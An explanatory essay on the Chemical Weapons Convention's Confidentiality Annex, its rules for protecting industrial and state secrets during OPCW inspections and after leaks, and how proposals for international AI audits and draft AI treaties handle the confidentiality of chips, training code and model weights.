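# The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex and the Protection of Secrets in AI Inspections

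## What does the Confidentiality Annex require, and why was it written?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the treaty that bans chemical weapons, came into force in 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Its members, known as States Parties, must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and may never make, keep, transfer or use them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and works under a Director-General.

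The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but, as Bernauer (1990) explained in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, left countries free to develop, produce and stockpile it. Closing that gap was difficult because many chemicals have both military and commercial uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. The Convention therefore defines chemical weapons largely by purpose. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, written before the treaty took effect, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspectors cannot check this from outside, so they have to enter private chemical plants as well as military sites.

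Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each State Party sends the OPCW declarations of its relevant chemicals, plants and activities. In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site to check what the state has reported. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one State Party requests because it suspects another of a violation, and the site need not be a declared one. In either kind of inspection, the team may see things unrelated to weapons, such as a manufacturing process that a company has spent years developing. The Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, limits what inspectors may ask for, record, keep and disclose. It is part of the treaty and binds States Parties as the articles do.

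Anyone who proposes to inspect an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory faces a similar conflict. To estimate how much computing went into a model, inspectors might count the specialised chips in a data centre, or read the logs that record which jobs ran on them and for how long. They might also read the code that controls the training, or test the finished model. The core of that model is its model weights, the numbers that the system learned in training, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Weights are expensive to produce, but a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte and can be copied onto a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. A rival who reads the code and logs can learn which training methods worked and skip the failed experiments.

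### How the Annex came about

Delegates negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva, and were working on secrecy before anyone proposed a separate annex. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989), dated 3 February, lists confidentiality in industry inspections among the subjects of one working group, and a draft classification system among its papers. Six days later, West Germany held a practice inspection at a multi-purpose plant that produced one of the listed chemicals. West Germany's report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1989) issued that April, presented the exercise as a test of the draft treaty's provisions.

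In a 1989 working paper, France proposed a single annex on confidential information. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the aim as consistency, since the annex would bring together provisions that belonged to several parts of the draft convention.

The annex was written because chemical companies feared for their business secrets and governments feared that inspectors would learn military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Greco thought that the concern about military secrets was growing in 1991. Some developing countries were citing it to oppose intrusive inspections, and the US administration had begun to favour a limited right to refuse inspections requested by another state.

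The main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for their information, and they met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. At a meeting in June 1991, they presented joint proposals on how inspectors should check that plants were not making weapons. They also tried to narrow the checks. CEFIC, the European industry federation, wanted a proposed extra type of inspection to cover only Schedule 1, the treaty's list of the chemicals most closely tied to weapons, partly to limit the loss of secrets. Most Western governments thought these inspections would be ineffective unless they also covered the chemicals on the other two lists, which industry uses far more.

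By 1991 the negotiators had a draft annex, which Greco found fragmentary, and next to it a draft scheme that sorted information into four categories:

1. information that the OPCW may release to the public;
2. information for States Parties only;
3. information for the Technical Secretariat only;
4. information that may not leave the inspected plant.

Greco suggested writing this scheme into the annex, which would have given states a further guarantee. The negotiators instead made the treaty require a classification system without setting one out, and the drafts from Geneva went to the commission that prepared the OPCW's launch. The result was the Policy on Confidentiality, a much longer document that the States Parties adopted in 1997 and the OPCW (2017) last revised twenty years later. The States Parties can change it by a decision of their conference, without amending the treaty.

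Greco also concluded that overly strict confidentiality rules could damage the confidence that inspections exist to create, because other countries have to see enough to believe the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants, had kept its secrets well, with few cases of alleged misconduct by staff and none of much significance. Yet more and more people were asking it to make its findings public.

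### The Annex part by part

The Annex has 23 paragraphs in four parts. Paragraphs 1 to 4 contain the general principles, starting with a rule of minimum information. The OPCW may require only the information it needs to do its work in a timely and efficient way, and it must specify as precisely as possible what a State Party has to show. The U.S. government took this to mean that the OPCW may not request, collect or retain anything unnecessary. The Annex later applies the same idea by limiting how much confidential material may leave a plant.

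Information is confidential if the State Party that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as such. The Director-General can also designate it as confidential if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the mechanisms for implementing the Convention. This covers material that a state has neglected to mark. Greco described a nearly identical test in the 1991 draft and thought both halves essential, because a state will protect its own interests but not necessarily the treaty.

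Despite its confidentiality rules, the Annex requires the Technical Secretariat to routinely give States Parties the data they need to satisfy themselves that other members are complying. This includes every State Party's initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, and any other information the Convention entitles all members to receive. A state that receives confidential material must protect it according to its level of sensitivity and, if asked, explain how it does so.

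The public gets much less information. The OPCW may publish general information about how the Convention is working, within limits set by the States Parties or their Executive Council, a smaller governing body. It may release other information if the state concerned expressly consents. Otherwise, it may release confidential information only through approved procedures and only where the Convention's needs require it.

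Under the OPCW's need-to-know rule, staff see confidential information only if their task requires it. As far as effective verification allows, the Technical Secretariat must also store its files in a form that does not directly identify the plant they describe. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can be kept locked up there. This provision preserves the purpose of the fourth category in the 1991 draft. It is probably the most reassuring rule in the Annex for a company, because staff in The Hague cannot leak a drawing that was never sent to them.

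Paragraphs 5 to 12 deal with staff. Every post has a written description that specifies how much confidential information its holder may see. Inspectors may ask only for what their mandate requires, and they may not record anything they learn by accident that has no bearing on compliance. Managers must consider each employee's record on confidentiality in performance reviews.

The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about it. The notice gives the government time to object, but the Annex does not oblige the Director-General to agree. States Parties have an explicit right to bar particular inspectors from their territory, but the U.S. government pointed out that they have no explicit right to stop an office employee in The Hague from reading their files.

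Staff also sign individual secrecy agreements, which last for their employment and five years afterwards. The separate ban on disclosure in paragraph 7 has no end date, so a former inspector who discloses confidential information in the sixth year after leaving still violates the Annex but no longer breaks a personal contract. The U.S. government explained the five-year limit by saying that the information would by then have lost much of its value to outsiders. That seems reasonable for a production schedule or a customer list, but it is less obvious for a process that a company expects to use for decades.

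Paragraphs 13 to 17 cover the conduct of inspections. A State Party may take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates compliance, and it may point out equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them finish effectively and on time, and must consider any proposals the state makes during the inspection for protecting such items. Their final report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. These rules apply to all inspections. Challenge inspections add a more detailed procedure called managed access, in which the state and the inspectors negotiate limits on what the team sees. For many sites, the OPCW and the government also conclude a facility agreement, which settles in advance matters such as which areas inspectors may enter,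 how they take samples and what access they have to records.

Paragraphs 18 to 23 cover breaches of confidentiality. The Director-General investigates them and disciplines staff who are at fault, and a special commission considers disputes between a State Party and the OPCW. The OPCW accepts no liability for what its employees disclose.

### Three levels of sensitivity

The Policy on Confidentiality turns these principles into working rules, including the classification system that the Annex calls for. The system has three levels, and the level depends on how much harm disclosure would do and how much advantage it would give someone else. The OPCW expressly counts harm to commercial firms.

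| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would prejudice the effectiveness or credibility of the Convention, or the interests of a State Party, a company, a government body or a citizen | General reports on the results of verification; routine confidential letters between a government and the Technical Secretariat |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to any of these | Unpublished technical information about production processes; facility agreements |
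| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the Convention, or to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples taken at an inspected site; a detailed list of customers and the quantities sold to each |

The examples are only guidance. Each State Party chooses the level for the information it provides, so the same kind of declaration can carry any of the three labels. An inspector who comes across something sensitive that has no label must treat it as Highly Protected until the state specifies otherwise. In a guide for national officials, the OPCW (2008) stressed that its staff strictly controlled even unclassified material from governments and would not release any of it without consent.

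A document's classification level determines how staff handle it. An employee normally needs a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a Highly Protected document, and each copy is numbered. Access to material at this level also requires written authorisation case by case. Under the 2008 guide, governments were not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. Their representatives had to make an appointment and hand the papers over in a specified room at headquarters, with two members of staff present to check their identity cards.

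Access to the document is decided separately, on a need-to-know basis. Rank gives no right of access, so a senior official may not read even a Restricted file unless their duties involve it. A junior analyst who works on a particular plant may see Highly Protected data about it. The OPCW treats every government as always needing to know whether the others are complying, so the declarations that all States Parties are entitled to receive go to all of them, whatever their classification.

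This is a change from the 1991 draft, in which a document's category determined who could read it. Governments choose their own labels, so if the highest level meant the fewest readers, a state could keep its declaration from its neighbours by marking it as very sensitive. Under the Policy, marking it this way leads to stricter handling, but the neighbours still receive it.

The Policy also forbids a State Party to use a confidentiality designation to conceal a violation, and the designation does not weaken the state's duty to demonstrate compliance. If, after full consultation, the inspectors maintain that information is relevant to compliance under their mandate, the inspected state may not object to its inclusion in their preliminary findings. The state can still prescribe how carefully the OPCW must protect that information.

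All of these rights belong to governments. The State Party designates information as confidential, takes protective measures during a visit, and can oblige the Director-General to open an investigation by alleging a breach. A chemical company whose process is at stake has none of these powers under the Annex. Greco noticed in 1991 that the draft didn't mention proposals from the companies that inspectors would visit. Greco doubted that it should, and suggested instead requiring States Parties to take the companies' suggestions into account where necessary. The final Annex contains no such requirement. Under the Policy, plant representatives take part in consultations before and during an inspection, and the OPCW weighs possible harm to firms when it classifies information. But a company that wants a document marked Highly Protected, or a room treated as sensitive, has to persuade its government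 to ask for it.

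## How are secrets protected during an inspection, and what happens when they leak?

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it is also one chemical step away from mustard gas. It is on Schedule 2, the second of the treaty's three lists, so the government declares a plant that makes it, and the OPCW may send a routine inspection. The inspectors have to find out whether the plant matches its declaration and whether anyone is diverting the chemical to weapons. The company wants them to learn as little as possible about its process.

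### From facility agreement to final report

The Convention calls for a facility agreement for a Schedule 2 plant unless the government and the OPCW agree to do without one. Paragraph 16 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires the agreement to cover access, sampling, which instruments the inspectors may use, and where confidential papers are kept. The agreement should also specify, as far as possible, how sensitive each kind of information is. Settling these points in advance avoids arguments when the inspectors arrive.

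Greco reported that the chemical industry strongly supported these agreements because they take account of each plant's features. But they were expensive to negotiate. Sweden proposed giving them up and inspecting more plants instead, and pointed out that the Technical Secretariat would then not need to store detailed descriptions of the sites. In the final treaty, plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals or unlisted organic chemicals get an agreement only if their government asks for one. These plants accounted for 147 of the OPCW's 200 industrial inspections in 2024 (OPCW, 2025), so the general rules probably matter more in practice than the agreements.

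When the team arrives, it discusses with officials and plant managers what each inspector may see. Early on, it needs a process flow diagram, which shows how the reactors, pipes and separators connect. The diagram helps an inspector judge whether the equipment could make something else, but it would also help a competitor copy the plant. Under paragraph 2(e) of the Annex, it can stay locked up at the plant, so the inspectors read it there and hand it back. The diagram gets no OPCW label because it never enters the OPCW's files, but the inspectors must protect what they have read as if it were Highly Protected, the top classification level.

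The inspectors still leave with whatever they remember, and nobody can check what that is, though they may never disclose it. An experienced chemical engineer may need only a few minutes with a diagram to learn something useful.

A sample carries a different risk, because later analysis can reveal more than anyone noticed on site. Traces of a catalyst or an unusual by-product may show how the company makes its product. The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality acknowledges this problem for samples that leave the site. These samples go to designated laboratories, which the OPCW has tested and approved, and each laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement. After the analysis, the laboratory must destroy the sample or return it to the Technical Secretariat, and the inspected state is told which it did. The sample and the results are classified as Highly Protected unless the state chooses a lower level.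 The company still has to trust that the laboratory ran only the tests it was supposed to.

Sampling is rare, however. According to OPCW figures, 55 of the 1,923 industrial inspections from 2015 to 2024 included sampling, or about 3 percent. None did in 2021 or 2022, and six did in 2024. The procedure for samples has therefore been used much less than the rules for documents.

Suppose the team also wants to check where the thiodiglycol went. Because paragraph 8 of the Annex limits inspectors to what their mandate requires, a manager could show them the customer list and let them add up the quantities and note that the total matches the plant's records. The names would stay at the plant, since under the Policy inspectors normally need a detailed customer list only on site. If one buyer looked like a front for a weapons programme, the inspectors could, after consulting the government, insist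 that the name was relevant to compliance and include it in their preliminary findings.

An inspector may see secrets that have no bearing on compliance, such as the recipe for a new catalyst on a whiteboard. Paragraph 8 forbids recording such incidental information, and under the Policy the inspector may not share it even with the rest of the team. If the whiteboard appears in the background of a photograph, the team must return the image or destroy it under the government's supervision.

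The OPCW defines information broadly enough to include dust on clothing and residue in a filter. Inspectors may therefore have to leave personal items outside a room, change their clothes or clean their instruments. They can send contaminated equipment under a joint seal to the Technical Secretariat, to be cleaned while a representative of the state watches. If nothing else works, the equipment stays at the plant. The state may not use any of these precautions to impede or delay the inspection.

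Before the inspectors leave, the government receives a list and copies of the material they have gathered. Material the government considers confidential may leave without its consent only if the government has received a copy. This is a strong protection because officials can check for themselves what is going to The Hague and don't have to rely on the inspectors' good character.

Paragraph 17 of the Annex limits the final report to facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the OPCW must also put those facts into a less sensitive form before sending them to anyone other than the inspected state. Most findings are mundane, and a report that a declaration is incomplete reveals very little about how to run a reactor. In 2024, inspectors recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of the 200 industrial inspections, and 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

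### Managed access in challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is harder because it begins with an accusation, and the site may be a military base with secrets that have nothing to do with chemistry. Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, which contains the detailed inspection rules, therefore provides for managed access. Under paragraph 48, the inspected state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
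- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off devices that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the three schedules, or the products into which these break down;
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings, instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

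In return, paragraph 49 requires the state to make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. Under paragraph 50, it could, for example, lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors cannot force the state to lift a cover, but their final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, so a state that hides too much risks looking guilty.

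Some of these measures limit inspectors more than others. Covering a radar screen hides nothing a chemical inspector needs. Testing samples only for chemicals on the Convention's schedules protects a company's formula very well, but it works only if the schedules are complete. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on them until 2020, so such a test could have missed it.

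The option of choosing buildings is called random selective access, and Britain had proposed it for sites important to national security. The host does not know in advance which buildings the inspectors will pick, so it cannot safely hide anything in them. If inspectors enter 10 of a base's 40 similar bunkers and only one holds chemical weapons, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it. If four bunkers hold them, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70 percent. The method is therefore better for finding a large stockpile than a few shells.

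Britain tested this in four practice inspections at military sites. According to Greco, the British concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store effectively without learning its secrets. That is encouraging, since few places are more sensitive. But Britain ran the trials on its own sites and presumably had no chemical weapons to hide there, so they are better evidence that a cooperative host can protect its secrets than that inspectors would catch a country that was cheating.

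East Germany suggested a different approach, in which an inspection would become more intrusive in stages, moving to the next only if the results so far made it necessary. The United States tested this approach in two trials. Greco thought it could complement managed access, and that both methods required inspectors to have some freedom to change their plans.

A challenge inspection also creates a risk of leaks that a routine one doesn't, because the accusing state may ask to send an observer and the inspected state may agree to admit them. The observer must then follow the OPCW's confidentiality rules, and the accusing state is responsible for any breach, but the observer is still an official of a government that may be hostile.

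Managed access has not yet been tested in a challenge inspection. The OPCW received no requests for one in 2024, and no State Party is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. The Technical Secretariat trains for these inspections, including how to negotiate access, and draws on lessons from other unusual missions. But nobody knows how a government under real suspicion would use its right to cover sensitive items, or whether other governments would believe the inspection's findings.

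### What happens after a breach

The Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach, even when no State Party has alleged one. The OPCW counts any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whether or not it was deliberate or caused harm. Staff can also violate their obligations without disclosing anything, for example by breaking the rules for handling a document in a way that creates a clear risk of a leak.

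The first step is a preliminary review of the evidence. If this finds enough evidence to proceed, the Director-General can bar a suspected employee from certain files, stop their pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. Investigators may examine records, interview staff and consult the governments concerned. They may also hear from the affected company, but only through representatives its government has nominated. If the work takes longer than three months, the Director-General should report on progress and explain the delay. The full report goes to those directly involved, and other States Parties can ask for a version without the confidential details.

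Current employees face the OPCW's ordinary disciplinary measures. The Director-General can reprimand former employees in writing, bar them from future jobs at the OPCW and take away financial entitlements, such as those linked to its provident fund, a staff savings scheme. These penalties might worry an inspector close to retirement, but they would probably not deter someone whom a competitor had offered several million dollars for a secret process.

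Only a national court can impose stronger penalties, but OPCW staff have immunity for their official acts. The Director-General may waive this immunity only for a serious breach, once the investigation has established who was responsible and that damage resulted. Even then, some country must have both jurisdiction and a law that covers the disclosure. The Policy urges States Parties to make sure such cases can go ahead, but each country decides whether its courts can hear them.

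If a state and the OPCW cannot settle a disagreement over a breach, the dispute goes to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality, usually called the Confidentiality Commission. Its 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups, serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. They try mediation first. If that fails, they issue a report with non-binding recommendations. The Commission can make a binding decision only between two States Parties that have both agreed to arbitration.

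The OPCW is not liable when a company's secrets leak, under paragraph 22 of the Annex. The OPCW's confidentiality policy leaves compensation to individual states, so what a company can recover depends on where its plant is.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets a company sue the US government, instead of the OPCW, for losses that an inspector causes. The company can seek compensation for the taking of its property, or damages for a tort, which is a civil wrong such as the misuse of a trade secret. The government has waived its immunity from these suits. To sue for a taking, the company must give a year's notice and produce initial evidence that an inspector or OPCW official took or disclosed its information without authorisation.

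This remedy puts the cost on the government that agreed to the inspections, but proving the source of a leak is difficult. A foreign rival that starts using a similar process may have learned it from an inspector, a former employee or a hacker, or developed it through its own research. Even if a court awards money, it cannot make the process secret again.

### The record since 1997

The Confidentiality Commission has probably never decided a dispute. The OPCW (2016) reported that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997. In her *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, OPCW Deputy Director-General Odette Melono (2024) still spoke of disputes only as something that might arise, and the members were preparing to practise on a mock case. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists the Commission's rules and the reports of its first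 two meetings, but no ruling.

Leaks have occurred, however. In April 2018, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held Syrian town. In March 2019, an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, an internal engineering assessment that cast doubt on the official account leaked online.

Director-General Fernando Arias opened an investigation in July 2019. Deputy Director-General Melono led it with help from two outside investigators and finished in February 2020, as she told States Parties in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing* (Melono, 2020). Arias announced that two former inspectors had violated their confidentiality obligations. But the investigation had taken about seven months, and by then the documents had spread around the world.

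Outsiders have also tried to steal the OPCW's information. In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wifi network, and the Netherlands expelled them. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an article on a website about the Arab world, describes the same attempt and says that Russia also secretly obtained a report on samples from the Skripal poisoning, which the Russian foreign minister quoted at a news conference. The report was by Switzerland's Spiez laboratory, one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. If Al-Bab is right, the leak came through the kind of outside laboratory that would analyse a sample from the thiodiglycol plant.

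These cases concerned investigations of chemical attacks, not trade secrets. Inspectors have visited thousands of plants, but there is no well-documented public case of a company losing an industrial secret because of an OPCW inspection. This is somewhat reassuring, since a series of obvious thefts would have been hard to keep quiet and would have given companies a reason to campaign against inspections.

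But it is weak evidence that no secrets have leaked. A company may never discover that a competitor learned something from an inspector. If it does suspect a leak, it has to persuade its government to complain, and neither gains much from telling customers and rivals that a valuable process has leaked. The OPCW also keeps its investigation proceedings confidential. The Director-General must report every year on breaches, alleged breaches and lost documents, but without revealing the confidential information itself.

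The OPCW can honour a secrecy request long after the information has become public. Eight countries have declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. The OPCW's report for 2024 names seven of them and calls the eighth "a State Party", because its government asked for its name to be classified as Highly Protected. Journalists and researchers have long identified it as South Korea. The omission does little harm, since the OPCW has verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, but it shows how much control a government can have over what the organisation says about it.

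Greco's warning that too much secrecy can weaken confidence came from nuclear inspections. By 1991, the main worry there was whether the International Atomic Energy Agency could warn governments about the spread of nuclear weapons in time for them to act. The Douma dispute shows that secrecy can also weaken confidence in chemical inspections. The public could read the leaked assessment but not all the confidential evidence behind the official conclusion, and so had no good way to judge which was right.

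## What do proposals for AI audits and treaties take from this regime?

AI proposals borrow the OPCW's inspections much more often than its rules on secrecy. Few, if any, cite the Confidentiality Annex by name. Most that mention the OPCW use it as a general example of international inspection. One detailed draft treaty takes its secrecy clause from nuclear safeguards agreements.

### What the proposals cite

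AI proposals often borrow the Convention's challenge inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using them at data centres. Under its general plan for visits, inspectors would check the chips' identifiers and activity logs, and the records of large training runs.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for challenge inspections and interviews with staff. A researcher's home government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The Convention's rule is more protective, because a representative of the state sits in and may object to questions irrelevant to the inspection. AI researchers would need this protection even more than chemical engineers, since a few sentences about recent work could give away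 a training method.

Other proposals borrow more loosely from the Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares limits on AI chips to the Convention's controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for stopping training runs above a certain size. It cites the OPCW, nuclear safeguards and export controls as evidence that countries can govern a dangerous technology through laws, checks and shared institutions.

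Much of their plan concerns chips. Governments would track them from the factory to the buyer, license their use and build limits into the hardware. Rivals who saw a register of chips would learn how much computing power a company has, but not how it trains its models, so the register would need less strict secrecy rules than an inspection of training code. The plan also includes reviews of computing logs, which could reveal more.

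The nuclear precedent is attractive because of its record of protecting secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as reporting that nobody had substantiated a leak of safeguards information since 1970 and no inspected government had complained of one. But much of that information concerns how much nuclear material a plant holds and where, which is probably less useful to a competitor than a few pages of AI training code.

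Some proposals seek the same protection without using the OPCW as a model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for checks that don't compromise an AI system's security or its developer's proprietary information, but mentions neither the OPCW nor the Annex. The board is attracted to checks built into hardware, partly because it is hard to find an auditor whom every country trusts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also rely mainly on technology, including special monitoring hardware and a data centre that rival countries have checked together. They think countries cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

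### Two draft treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). In November 2025, MIRI staff Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related draft.

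Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. They ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require countries to report those above 10<sup>22</sup>, which is about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The upper limit is low, at about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024.

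The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires the coalition's information office to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. It cites a very similar sentence in INFCIRC/153, the model for the IAEA's safeguards agreements. The draft also requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information and to report only what is pertinent to the agreement. These principles are sensible, but the Confidentiality Annex adds rules for carrying them out, such as individual secrecy agreements, limits on what each employee may see and a procedure for investigating leaks. The draft's articles on inspections have no equivalent rules, but the draft leaves many details to future annexes, where negotiators could add them.

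Unlike the Annex, both drafts would legally protect employees who report suspected violations in good faith, and would void any contract that forbids such reports. This provision deliberately weakens secrecy, since a company's engineer could take confidential evidence of a banned training run to the coalition.

The MIRI draft protects training code and data more strictly than model weights. A country must submit all the training code and data for a run above the lower limit. The coalition's staff get supervised access, the system logs what they look at, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from the site. This resembles the OPCW's practice of leaving sensitive diagrams locked up at the plant. But the next paragraph of the draft requires the country to hand over checkpoints on request, including the final model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, so the coalition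 could still obtain the most valuable file at the site.

The coalition must also give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, without filtering it. Inspectors from both countries must approve each reported run in person. A Chinese official could therefore read an American company's training code, and an American official could read a Chinese company's. Another article bars countries from getting access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. This presumably covers checkpoints, although the draft does not explain how the article fits with the ban on filtering. The draft provides no such protection for code or data.

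Scher and colleagues propose this because they expect that neither government would trust an international body's conclusions without doing its own analysis. The OPCW sends declarations to all States Parties for a similar reason, but a declaration doesn't explain how to copy a process. Under the MIRI draft, the two governments would receive information that comes closer to doing so. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their plan, and accept them because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

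The website draft takes almost the opposite approach. Under its Article IV, the treaty's agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every member enough evidence to judge. This confidentiality rule is stricter than the OPCW's and would suit companies better, but a government that distrusted the agency would have little to check for itself.

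| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft | Website draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a challenge inspection | Any State Party can request one, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it | The Executive Council, by consensus | The Executive Council, by majority |
| Time until inspectors get in | Up to about five days after the minimum notice | 24 hours | 24 hours |
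| Yearly limit on challenge inspections | None | 20 per country | 20 per country |
| What leaves the site | Samples if necessary, and copies of relevant records | Checkpoints on request | Checkpoints on request |
| Who receives confidential information | All States Parties for declarations; otherwise those who need to know | The United States and China receive everything | Nobody outside the agency, unless it finds a violation in a declared run |

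The MIRI draft's Executive Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Because it decides by consensus, either could veto a challenge inspection of its own data centres. This protects their secrets very well, but it makes challenge inspections less of a threat to cheats than they are under the Convention, where the accused country cannot refuse. The website draft's majority rule is better on this point if the council has enough members.

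The 24-hour deadline makes sense because someone can delete files much faster than they can dismantle a chemical plant. But it leaves the host less time to prepare for managed access. The MIRI draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but does not specify how an inspector and a host would settle a disagreement about a particular room or file.

It also lets the head of its technical body release detailed information to governments or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The OPCW has no comparable power. People who fear extinction would find this exception hard to oppose, but a company would worry about how one official might interpret it.

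### An inspectorate modelled on the OPCW

In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students spent two days studying AI governance with data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. One team's paper, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. When a treaty had only two members, they inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. When it had more, an international body did the inspecting in 47 percent of cases. International bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

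In *Who Watches?*, another team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) used the same 99 mechanisms, although it counted 31 agreements. The team found that international bodies handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a country's compliance, but only 21 percent of all mechanisms.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate that would copy the OPCW as an institution, especially in how it involves industry. It would have three layers:

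- a global network that continuously monitors electricity use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that companies volunteer;
- visits to sites after something unusual appears or a government asks, as well as routine visits to the most important facilities;
- challenge inspections that start automatically when computing activity looks suspicious.

The automatic trigger is meant to solve a problem with the OPCW's system, which is that governments are reluctant to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. But automatic inspections would also expose more secrets, because some would be set off by false alarms. For example, a sudden rise in a data centre's electricity use might come from a banned training run or from a popular new product.

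The figures are good evidence of who usually inspects, but not of how well the inspections worked or whether anyone's secrets leaked. For AI, they suggest different arrangements depending on who joins the treaty. A treaty with a hundred members would need an international body, since so many countries could not easily organise inspections of each other. But a treaty between the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are concentrated, would look more like the Cold War agreements, in which each side sent its own inspectors. The proposal does not mention the Annex and leaves the rules on access for later work.

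### Random checks and the failed biological protocol

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to reduce what inspectors need to see. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, choose chips or racks at random, and check whether anyone had tampered with their remote monitoring. They would not need to read the training code.

Random checks can be efficient. If someone has tampered with 1 percent of the chips in a very large data centre, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1 percent, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Even perfect sampling would show only that the monitoring is intact, so the method works only if the monitoring can detect a banned run.

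Belfield would also limit which countries do the inspecting. An international AI agency would probably start with US allies and leave out China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. This would make companies' secrets safer, but the agency could not check what one of the two leading AI powers was doing.

Belfield's caution about trade secrets comes partly from the history of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspectors. In the 1990s countries began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and site visits. The US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it because companies feared losing trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, also says the United States rejected a way of verifying the convention because it might expose proprietary information.

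The draft protocol had a confidentiality article worded much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but it did not persuade the companies. They had some reason to be more nervous than chemical manufacturers. A drug company may depend on a microbial strain it has spent years improving, and a thief who takes a few living cells can grow more. In this respect the strain is more like model weights than a chemical process.

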